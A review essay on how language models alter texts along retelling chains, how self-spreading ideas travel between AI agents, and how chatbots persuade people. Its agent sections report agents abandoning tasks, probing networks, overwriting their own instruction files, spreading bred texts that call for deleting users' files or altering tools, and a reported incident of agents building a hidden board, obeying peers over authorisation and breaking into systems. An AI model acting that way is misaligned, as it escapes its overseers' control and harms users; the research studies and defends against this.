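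Alyukov and colleagues therefore want search engines to work with news organisations to fill data voids, and to pass warnings about thin results on to chatbots. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks that enter training data may also greatly improve models' answers. Search engines can also show no summary when the evidence is poor. Microsoft's search engine now shows only links, without a summary, for the failed questions that NPR sent to the company.

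## What changes when models pass a text along a chain

A web page may go through several models before anyone reads the result. One model summarises it, another works the summary into a report, and a third turns the report into an email. Each model works only from the previous version, so small changes can add up. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for almost a century, using transmission chains in which one person reads a story and retells it to the next, as in the telephone game. Researchers have now run transmission chains with models as well.

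### The first chains

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments on people. They asked it for a shorter summary and allowed it to leave things out. They then gave each summary back to ChatGPT with the same prompt until it had written three. They ran five of these three-step chains per experiment and registered their predictions in advance.

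ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people in all five experiments. The last column gives the estimated percentage-point gap in the share of details it kept.

| Favoured content | Example | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a gender stereotype | A wife cooks for a dinner party | She goes out for drinks with friends | 6 |
| Negative | A passenger sits beside a man with a bad cold | The airline moves her to business class | 12 |
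| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps and misses a lecture | 32 |
| Threatening | A running shoe's strap can sprain ankles | The shoe's fabric may smell | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange | Hairs from a man's chin turn into spiders | Other details of an invented creation myth | 8 |

ChatGPT's summaries also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. For example, one story mentions a man taking an old woman's bag, which could mean that he is helping her or robbing her.

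Psychologists often explain these preferences in people by evolution, since ignoring a threat is more dangerous than ignoring good news. That explanation can't apply directly to a model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT picked up the preferences from its training text, which people had written and preserved according to their own preferences. Its preferences didn't match people's exactly. ChatGPT kept gossip better than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. Early in the chain, people had also kept more of the details that broke the stereotype than of those that fit it, which ChatGPT never did.

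Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single request to summarise is enough to produce these biases. But most of the experiments used only one or two stories, and ChatGPT's summaries of the same story varied little. The five repeats are therefore better evidence about those stories than about threatening or negative content in general.

### Measuring where a text drifts

Perez and colleagues ran longer chains to look for cultural attractors, the forms that texts settle into when they are repeatedly rewritten. They passed each of 20 human-written texts through 50 steps, five times for each combination of six models and three instructions. The instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty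 and length.

To find an attractor, the team compared each text's score at the start of a chain with its score at the end, and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

If *s* is 0, every text ends at the same score whatever its initial score, and if *s* is close to 1, the differences between texts remain. The strength of the attractor is therefore 1 − *s*. Its position is the score that a chain would leave unchanged, which is *I*/(1 − *s*).

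Suppose *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.5. A text that starts at 1,000 characters ends the chain at 300 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 800. A second chain would shorten it to 700, a third to 650, and further chains would bring it closer to the attractor at 300/(1 − 0.5) = 600. If *I* is 540 and *s* is 0.1, the attractor is also 600, but only one chain is needed to shorten the text to 640.

A straight-line fit can give only one attractor, even when texts settle in two places. With two Llama models, the texts ended up in two clusters of positivity scores, and an average position describes neither cluster.

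Attraction was strongest when the instruction was to continue a text and weakest when it was to rephrase one. A model that continues a story has to write most of the new text itself, so its own tendencies affect the result more than when it rephrases and has to stay close to what it received. Further tests with instructions that differed only in how much freedom they allowed confirmed this. Choosing tokens more randomly also strengthened attraction for the two more constrained tasks, but not for continuing, where the model already had plenty of freedom.

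Toxicity had a stronger attractor than the other three properties, and quickly fell to almost zero. Length had a weaker attractor, and its direction varied by model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. Perez and colleagues suggest that post-training has the strongest effect on qualities that people agree about, and most people dislike toxic text but differ on how long an answer should be. When they compared two models before and after post-training, they found that it had strengthened the attractor for toxicity but barely moved the end point, because the models already drifted towards harmless text before it. The selection of training data may explain that earlier drift.

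Someone who tests models on only one answer can therefore choose the wrong one for a chain. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic versions than Llama 3 8B, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic.

### A hundred steps with Gemini 3 Flash

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) extended the chain to 100 steps and ran it 100 times for each text. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3 Flash received the latest version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After the last step, the model rewrote the text for a human reader. Across five studies, they tracked facts, certainty, viewpoints, arguments and emotions.

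The first study used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The article contained 26 details, such as names, dates, figures and quotations. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived, in a text of about 50 words. The number was already close to nine after 20 steps, whereas about 21 would have been left if each detail had run the same small risk of being lost at every step. It hardly changed after that. Once a text contains only what the model treats as important, the same instruction leads to little further cutting.

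The city's name survived in every chain, and amounts of money usually did too. Between a quarter and a half of people's names survived. Half of the quotations, percentages and hedges (words such as "likely" that mark a claim as uncertain) disappeared within one to three steps. A reader at the end of the chain would learn what the city was planning but not who objected or why.

Ghafouri and Ferrara think that this makes tentative claims look certain. The library article is weak evidence for that, because the tracked claims disappeared as quickly as the hedges, and a claim that is no longer in the text can't mislead readers. Their second study tested certainty directly. It used ten short texts that made the same points about artificial sweeteners and weight, in language ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 (very hesitant) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts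 started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so hesitant texts became firmer and overconfident ones milder. The texts that began as confident still ended about a quarter of a point higher.

Some other models tend to make claims more certain instead of moving them towards the middle. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models raised a sentence's certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. A pull towards the middle should weaken confident sentences as readily as it strengthens cautious ones, but most of the models weakened confident sentences less often. Two of them even strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that were already confident.

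When models rewrote sentences repeatedly, the scientific sentences changed mostly at the first step, but the medical ones kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one step and 40% after five. Models were not clearly more or less likely to strengthen scientific claims they agreed with, so they do not seem to be promoting their own beliefs here. Explicitly asking models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the scientific sentences still became more or less certain.

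Ghafouri and Ferrara's third study began with a text on data privacy that presented three viewpoints, each with trade-offs. By the end of the chain, an average of 0.9 viewpoints remained, judging by keywords, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned trade-offs. The model often replaced the disagreement between people with a list of factors to consider, but it seldom took a side.

The fourth study covered two disputes, over allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes and over inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text contained two arguments for each side, one that earlier research suggested people would find strong and one that it suggested they would find weak. On average, 25% of the key phrases in the strong arguments survived, compared with 14% in the weak ones, while arguments for and against survived about equally well. When each argument was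 passed along on its own, the strong ones had little or no advantage. This suggests that strong arguments displace weak ones when a model has to choose between them.

The evidence for crowding out is limited because the 1,000 chains used only eight arguments. Weak arguments lost 15 percentage points to competition and strong ones lost 3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The strong arguments also came first and third in both texts, so their position may have helped them.

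The last study used social media posts about changing jobs. Highly emotional posts lost the most intensity, with one falling from 6.8 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale and another from 5.1 to 1.5. Their intensity did not converge on one level, so a common default describes certainty better than emotion. Each post in a second set expressed one main emotion, and the table shows how often a judging model still identified it.

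| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Disgust mostly turned into hope or anxiety along the chain, and hope turned into joy. Anger and anxiety lasted until the model had to address a person, and then often became hope. The judge had to choose one of the five emotions, so a post that had become much calmer could still be labeled angry.

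### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each study, some to read the originals and others to read versions from the end of the chain. People who read the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the final version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. The final version no longer named him, so this result measures what the text had lost more than how well people remembered it. These readers did notice a problem and rated the final version as less informative.

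The higher credibility ratings come from the sweetener texts, so the experiment did not show that people trusted the same text more while learning less from it. On a seven-point scale, the hesitant text's credibility rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 after rewriting, and the assertive text's rose from 3.4 to 4.3. The originals were deliberately hesitant or overconfident, so an ordinary editor might also have made them more credible. Greater credibility did not make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

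Being more polished did not improve the other texts. Readers rated the final version of the campus debate much less fair to both sides than the original (4.5 versus 6.5). They also considered safety more important than readers of the original did, but the two groups hardly differed in their support for inviting the speaker. The emotional posts seemed less genuine after the chain, and readers felt less connected to the people who wrote them.

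### Why one model kept the alarm and another muted it

In 2023, ChatGPT was more likely to keep threats and bad news, while in 2026 Gemini calmed emotional posts and turned anxiety into hope. These findings conflict partly because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details remained, while the emotion studies scored tone. A summary can keep the warning about sprained ankles and state it calmly. Threatening content also survived fairly well in the 2026 chains. The argument about violence on campus kept as many of its key phrases alongside rival arguments as it did alone, and anger and anxiety outlasted hope.

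A real difference may remain, but the two experiments can't show what causes it because they used different models, instructions, texts and numbers of steps.

The best evidence that instructions matter is the last step of the 2026 chains, which changed only the instruction, not the model or the text. One hundred steps addressed to other agents had reduced the share of anxious posts by 4 percentage points, and one step addressed to a person then reduced it by 69 points. But the 2023 prompt did not say who the summary was for, so this result does not show what Gemini would have done with that prompt.

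Models given the same task also differ. When rewriting medical sentences, Llama 3.3 70B lowered certainty more often than it raised it, unlike the other four models that Belem and colleagues tested. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) examines another human bias, the tendency to find a claim truer after seeing it repeatedly. It reports the bias in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but not in GPT-5-nano, although earlier research had found it in an older OpenAI model. The biases ChatGPT showed in January 2023 may likewise have disappeared from some later models and not others.

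Differences between finished models don't show whether pretraining or post-training caused them. Only Perez and colleagues compared the same models before and after post-training, and they found limited support for the idea that post-training mutes negative content. Post-training strengthened the models' tendency to make texts less toxic but did not clearly make texts more positive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of the biases to last because developers were unlikely to consider a preference for gossip or threats harmful and train it away. Running their stories through current models, before and after post-training and with both instructions, would distinguish between the explanations.

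### How much the instruction decides

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that researchers' instructions to the models often create the social behaviour the researchers then report. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for simulations of human groups: varied profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the researcher, unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and comparison with real human data. An audit of 576 simulations found that 91.1% failed to meet at least one requirement. Current models correctly identified what an experiment was about in 65.2% of cases, so they could produce the result they were expected to.

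The critique includes a repeat of a telephone game in which GPT-3.5 passed 20 texts along chains of 15 agents. The original instructions told each agent to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the messages drifted from the source significantly faster. A third version told agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and its results did not differ significantly from those with no accuracy instruction. The third version's results also varied more, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two versions are alike.

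Another repeated experiment was about the spread of fake news. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what they already believe. Removing that sentence cut the share of agents who ended up believing the news from 56% to 33%.

The same criticism applies in part to the chains described above. Texts shrink because the models are asked for the important parts or for a shorter story, and either request requires leaving something out. But neither request calls for dropping quotations sooner than place names, or for keeping sprained ankles and leaving out the smell, so the models' own tendencies are needed to explain much of what they selected.

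*The PIMMUR Principles* also faults the chains run by Perez and colleagues because their agents only paraphrase and have no memory. This is a serious objection if the chains are meant to predict how rumours change among people. *Bias Cascade* (Yao, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Across 30 classic social experiments, models that judged an outcome correctly often failed to reproduce it when they acted out the experiment, and they did worse as the chain of causes grew longer. *The PIMMUR Principles* says its critique does not apply to research on how groups of machines behave in their own right. In a working system, the instructions help determine the output, and there may be no neutral instruction to compare them with.

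A different instruction can prevent most of the loss. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models relay work briefs containing 12 facts and told each one to reissue the complete brief. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived six steps in every format tested. When the instruction also asked the model to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, every fact survived. A model with only 1.5 billion weights kept between 61% and 82% of the facts. Its briefs lost few facts after the first step when they used a fixed set of labelled fields, but kept losing them when written in free prose.

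A list of facts is easier to pass on than what an agent has learned by doing a task. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that all six models tested lost knowledge when one agent briefed its successor.

Models that relay a text accurately also preserve its errors. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no later agent could have worked it out. Sending the original document along with each new version would at least let an agent check.

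## Ideas that spread from agent to agent

The models in these chains passed a text on because a researcher told them to. An idea could travel further if it gave each agent a reason to pass it on, as a religion does when its teachings include finding more converts. Papadopoulos and colleagues designed their mind viruses to do this and tested whether they could spread through groups of agents by persuasion. Some did, but their spread depended heavily on the model and the setting, and a one-paragraph warning stopped nearly all of them.

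### The life cycle of a mind virus

An agent that adopts an idea sends another agent a message arguing for it. If the second agent accepts the idea and saves it in a file, it can reread the file after losing its context, then message a third agent. If any step fails, the idea stops spreading along that path.

It is hard to guess which wording will carry an idea through all these steps, so the team searched by mutation and selection. A language model called Kimi K2.5 wrote variations on a pool of candidate texts, a job that Claude models refused. The team tried each variation on groups of agents, scored how well it spread, kept the best and had Kimi vary those. Because the researchers decided what counted as success, the experiment shows that such ideas are possible, but not how often they would arise by themselves.

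### Six agents on a coding project

In the first setting, six agents worked for 30 turns each. Five took programming tasks from a shared queue and could write files, run commands and message one another. The sixth had one of four ideas in its instructions and could only send messages. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for AI welfare, were benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people.

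The benign ideas spread more widely than the harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents left their programming tasks to design software for translating whale calls. They also planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents that had come to believe in AI supremacy wrote scripts to keep their slogans in place and probed the surrounding computer network. Such probing happened in only one of 20 trials, but talk of converting or "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined was much more common, even between agents that had started out without the idea.

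The original carrier did much of the spreading itself. When it could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest, few agents adopted the idea. These results may therefore be due more to one very persistent agent than to the idea's ability to spread on its own.

### A chain of brief meetings

The second setting has no persistent colleague. Agents meet in pairs for ten turns each and then lose their contexts. Each agent that has adopted the idea then meets new agents. Every agent has a memory file and a SOUL.md file that describes its character and goals. The software loads SOUL.md into the agent's instructions each time the agent starts, an arrangement borrowed from OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents.

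For these chains, the team also bred ideas that called for an action: advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programmer's tools, deleting a user's files, or installing software from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small early drop, their infection rates stayed roughly constant from one meeting to the next. A fifth idea, which called for stealing secrets, never spread on Haiku.

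Success at the next meeting depended on where the carrier had stored the idea.

| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of carriers | Next agent adopted it | Carrier failed to spread it | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

To meet the growth condition, a carrier has to meet at least two new agents at the soul file's 55% (1/0.55 = 1.8) and at least six at the other files' 17% (1/0.17 = 5.9). With three meetings per carrier, 100 initial carriers would lead to about 1,200 carriers in the fifth round if all carriers used the soul file, and about three if all used other files.

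Most of the gap comes from carriers that never raise the subject. An agent that finds the idea in an ordinary file often ignores it, but one that finds it in its instructions usually acts on it. When the carrier does raise the idea, the success rates are 71% for the soul file (55 out of 77 meetings) and 55% for other files (17 out of 31).

This suggests a simple precaution, stopping agents from editing the file that the software loads into their instructions. The benefit might be smaller than the table implies, because the agents chose where to store the idea, and those that kept it out of the soul file may already have been less convinced.

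The calculation also assumes that carriers are much alike. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations of attacks that pass between agents through the artifacts they write and read. Among agents infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the end, 43% infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 62% of the infections. When spread is this uneven, many ideas die out early by chance, even if each carrier passes them to more than one other agent on average. Defenders could also prevent much of the spread by checking only what the most widely read agents write.

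### Drift and exact copying

The team sent the political and moral ideas along chains of up to ten meetings. It counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything likely to make it spread the message, whether or not the original idea remained. The team also asked the agents questions designed to bring the idea out, such as how to shut down a fleet of outdated AI agents.

In some chains, the idea weakened while the infection rate held steady. A case for American dominance turned into the remark that agents depend on the computers they run on. A demand for AI rights became a promise among agents to take one another seriously. The idea of AI supremacy became a plan to wait until humans set the goals.

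Part of the change came from agents mixing the new message with the default soul file's advice to be helpful and resourceful. They also reworded the message each time, usually towards a version they found more acceptable. This is the process Sperber described, and it resembles the drift of neutral texts in chains.

Infection continued anyway because of selection. A message stops spreading through any agent that drops the request to pass it on, but it can spread just as widely without its political content. The messages that survive therefore keep the request, along with whatever content agents will accept.

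The most successful texts from the breeding process countered drift by instructing agents to copy them word for word, like a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole soul file with such a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more reluctant to change its soul file and passed the text on in separate files. Dawkins listed accurate copying among the qualities of a successful replicator, and the texts evolved this quality during breeding, although they started without it.

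But for the political and moral ideas, the team scored texts higher if they kept the original idea intact. Without that scoring, a diluted version that spreads equally well would be at no disadvantage. Ideas that arise among agents on their own may therefore be blander than the ones in this experiment.

A longer test came closer to natural selection. The team passed the four action ideas through 20 meetings without further breeding, deleting every file except the soul file between meetings. All four ideas survived, two of them mostly word for word and two with accumulated changes. When the team tried the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, some spread better than the originals. Successful changes included crediting the text to a particular agent, which resembles Boyd and Richerson's indirect bias, and replacing commands with gentler wording. Chance may explain some of the improvement,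 because a rate near 50% measured in 50 meetings has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and luck is likely to have raised the measured rate of the best of several versions.

### Consciousness, persistence and resonance

Many of the evolved texts sound alike, even when their subjects differ. They dwell on consciousness and surviving memory loss, mention echoes and resonance, and address agents as nodes in a network. An obvious explanation is that selection favoured these themes because they help an idea spread.

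The team checked this by having Kimi write new texts without selection. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the evolved ones. Resonance appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the evolved ones. Talk of a coming great convergence appeared in 50% of the new texts but only 14% of the evolved ones, so selection may have worked against it. Most of the themes evidently came from what Kimi associates with spreading ideas, and other models showed similar associations. The task also encouraged the themes, since the share of texts with consciousness or persistence dropped to 53% when the team removed wording from Kimi's instructions that might suggest the themes, including mentions of wiped contexts.

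The themes may still help a little. Rewriting the texts without them usually reduced the spread of harmful ideologies, though some texts spread well without them. For the action ideas, rewriting sometimes reduced spread and sometimes increased it. The team also steered two models by adding an activation pattern linked to the themes, and both then contacted other agents more often. But the pattern may partly have captured appeals to spread the message, which would also increase contact.

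Similar themes appear in personas that users spread between chatbots and in conversations between copies of one model. These themes look like a cultural attractor that many language models share, though nobody has explained where it comes from.

### Which agents resist, and how a warning protects them

Capability did not reliably predict resistance. In the chain of meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the team put an idea in Sonnet's soul file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding project. The team had bred the ideas on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so another model's low rate may be partly due to wording that didn't suit it. This is less likely for Sonnet, because breeding ideas specifically against it also failed.

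An agent's situation also affected how susceptible it was. Agents with nothing to do and a blank soul file were the most susceptible. Tasks protected agents mainly by distracting them, since a carrier that found unfinished work in its files often did not pass the idea on. A fully written personality was not enough to protect an agent. One that was playing a pirate still adopted an idea, which it expressed in pirate dialect. Agents were more suspicious when their instructions said they were meeting through a social network.

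The strongest protection was a paragraph in the soul file. It explained that some ideas promote their own spread, and told the agent not to comply with requests to do something and pass the request on. The team used the first draft of this paragraph, and with it in place, none of the action ideas spread. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the idea from their files and leave a note about what had happened, so the protection spread through the same messages and files as the idea.

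The team then bred new ideas to get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one meeting. This test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and a text that makes an agent ignore its instructions might still succeed. But the defender has an advantage, because a mind virus of this kind must include a request to pass it on, and the agents have been warned to distrust such requests.

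The same rule could make agents refuse useful requests. An agent that learns that Tennick Bridge has closed should tell the other agents planning deliveries, and they should tell others. Infection rates don't measure how often a warned agent would refuse to pass on such news.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that contagion needs both a path that carries information and a recipient that acts on it. A warning affects only the recipient. Developers can also close paths, for example by preventing agents with separate tasks from writing to the same storage.

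### Bias that no message mentions

A warning about ideas that come with a request to spread them may not help if an agent can influence others without stating the idea. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested this with six agents in a line. Some three-digit numbers make a model more likely to name a particular animal, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. The team told the first agent to love one of these numbers and to share that love with the next agent, then asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the fewer than 1% of conversations that mentioned the target animal.

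When the target was "lion", numbers linked to lions made the first agent name the animal 427 times as often as an agent that had taken part in no conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. These figures exaggerate the hidden influence, because talking about any number changed the answers. Compared with randomly chosen numbers, the linked numbers raised the rate about 20-fold in the first agent and 2.1-fold in the sixth. In the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

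The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a line of three agents, the team compared numbers that had made the model more accurate on a test of common misconceptions with numbers that had made it less accurate. The average gap in accuracy between the two kinds was 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The model scored 78.7% under neutral instructions and about 71% to 74% after talking about either kind of number.

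The links between numbers and animals are specific to each model, so a group of agents running on different models should be harder to influence this way. The bias also weakens as it passes from agent to agent, whereas text that is copied exactly can arrive unchanged. But a content filter would find nothing obviously suspicious in the messages, and rewording them might not remove the bias.

### Moltbook and its religion

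Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to 18 March 2026 for mind viruses. They excluded a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts, then used keywords followed by a language model to find attempts to spread something. This search identified about 2,000 posts by some 400 accounts.

Several of the attempts looked successful until the team checked who was posting. The most prominent was an invitation to write in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in all future posts. Seven accounts with closely matched timing, probably run by one person, wrote most of the posts. A few other agents followed the instructions, but activity died out soon after the seven accounts stopped. An idea that doesn't meet the growth condition can still look popular while someone keeps adding copies.

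Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion with its own website, did somewhat better. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others joined in and stayed active for a while after the main account slowed down. The religion also offered a program that overwrote an agent's soul and memory files with its teachings. Fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated the installation instructions, so the program seems to have done little to get other agents to spread the religion.

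It is also unclear how much this religion spread from one agent to another. Crustafarianism became popular among people online, and some of them may have told their agents to take part or dictated the agents' posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that people running bots were behind much of the behaviour on Moltbook that seemed to emerge from the agents.

Their search could have missed subtler ideas that don't use the expected words. To test the setting directly, they built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to breed ideas that would spread through its posts. Even a harmless idea never spread from an agent that had adopted it to another agent. Agents distrusted the posts and were distracted by other subjects, and those that did adopt the idea wrote vague philosophical versions that convinced no other agents. The team had some success only when a program overwrote the agent's soul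 file, which is closer to an ordinary computer infection than to persuasion.

Attackers on an open network also have little need for a mind virus, since they can reach every agent by posting many times themselves. A mind virus would be more useful to them inside a company, where outsiders can contact only a few agents and the agents with valuable permissions are several steps away. If many agents became infected, the company might have to reset most of them at once, because any it missed could infect the others again.

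### Agents that took up one another's goals

A different kind of spread occurred in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests created a hidden message board and broke into outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and information for what they called the swarm. One hesitated because an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted approval with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join.

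Unlike the mind viruses in the experiments, this cooperation could spread without instructions to copy the messages, because many of the agents were stuck on similar tasks and the board gave them practical help as well as goals. The tendency to communicate also outlasted the messages. Engineers cleared the first board while repairing the system in early July, and the agents made another within days. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began when models generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. The tendency was therefore in the weights, and deleting infected files would not have been enough to stop it.

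OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In a later test, it found that running these models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. In the mind virus experiments, too, the same weights behaved very differently when the setting changed.

### Conventions, networks and built-in results

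Agents can influence one another even when nobody is trying to spread anything. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had pairs of agents choose names and rewarded them for choosing the same one. Groups settled on a shared name without central direction, and sometimes developed strong preferences that the individual agents didn't have. A minority of agents that never changed their choice could then move the whole group to a different name. Because the game rewards matching, it makes sense for the other agents to give way. They might be less likely to do so on a question of fact.

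Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) studied factual beliefs in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*. They placed 48 agents in networks and asked them whether statements about medical treatments were correct, for example that a certain drug treats asthma. Over ten rounds, each agent saw its neighbours' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, then answered again. Some networks had random links, and others had tight clusters joined by a few shortcuts.

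Giving agents roles such as physician or mathematician changed how individuals revised their answers but had little effect on how far the group agreed. The type of network also made little difference. Savcisens and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced some of the general-purpose models with versions fine-tuned for fields such as medicine and chemistry. In an earlier set of 1,280 runs, this more than doubled the shift in agreement. Some agents also became opinion leaders, and when they changed their answers, their neighbours tended to follow.

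Copies of one model with the same role begin with identical answers, so a network has little disagreement to resolve. This fits the earlier point that copies of a model are poor checks on one another. Giving one model 48 job titles is therefore a weak substitute for using 48 different agents. The finding about networks covers only agents that exchanged counts and roles, but in the coding project, where agents had to persuade one another, limiting who could message whom made a large difference.

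Experiments like these can also create the effects they appear to find. Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, audited a simulator in which agents seemed to amplify one another's biases when they worked with images. The measure compares the unevenness of the agents' answers with that of isolated agents working with text, and a score of 1 means no difference. The image runs averaged 1.40 and the text runs 0.84. When Liu switched off the one part of the simulator that treated images differently, the image runs fell to 0.87, because the programmers had built the amplification into that part.

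An earlier result from real models had also been misleading. A text exchange scored 3.3 with five repetitions, but about 1 with more repetitions and better controls. Runs with real images still scored 1.72, but this doesn't establish that a bias spread, because image runs in the simulator scored about 1.5 even when the agents could not communicate. Images may make answers more uneven. The communication method also mixed 30% of the group's average into each agent's answers, so some convergence would occur whatever the models did.

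### Testing what a model passes on

Developers already test what models say to users, and they could also test what models pass to one another. They would place copies of a model in realistic groups, such as a programming team, a simulated business or a private social network. One agent would introduce a claim, a political position or a turn of phrase during normal work, and the developers would track it through the group's messages and files. If false or harmful ideas spread easily, the developers would have a reason to delay the model's release.

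Liu's audit suggests that such a test should include runs of the same group without the introduced idea, since the agents might have reached it anyway, and runs in which the agents can't communicate, to see how much they change by themselves. Testers should also repeat the runs enough times to measure chance variation. Testing groups that mix different models would show whether an idea depends on one model's tendencies.

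It also helps to measure separately how often an idea appears, whether it can reach other agents, and how they respond to it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* tests only the response. It gives an agent a record of unsafe work that another model has already begun, then checks whether the agent continues the work or stops it. This is quicker than waiting for a rare idea to arise, but an agent may treat a ready-made record differently from a message sent by another agent.

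Testers should include true and useful ideas among those they introduce, because otherwise a model that passes nothing on would look perfectly safe. They could score the spread of true and false reports separately and require true reports to spread much more than false ones. They would also need to check what remains of each report after several retellings.

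## How models pass ideas on to people

Models also pass ideas to people, who can repeat them to others who never use a model. Researchers have good measurements of how far a chatbot can move someone's opinion when instructed to, but they know much less about whether that person then persuades anyone else.

### Chatbots that argue

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A model's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people it tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

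The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points in conversation but only 6.9 with a 200-word message, so conversation itself seems to help. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but the British result rests on far more data. A month after the British conversations, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

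People's opinions of election candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is still more than television advertisements usually achieve, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

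Individual people differ widely from these averages. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 argued against each participant's starting opinion, and participants restated their belief after each of its messages. The researchers collected 255 completed conversations and sorted 84 of the belief records into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended about 4 points from where they started. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back and ended about 44 points away. The average change for all 84 would be about 23 points, which is typical of neither group. The sample is small, and asking people for their opinion after every message may change how they respond.

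### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training, comparing two versions of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with only "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
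| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

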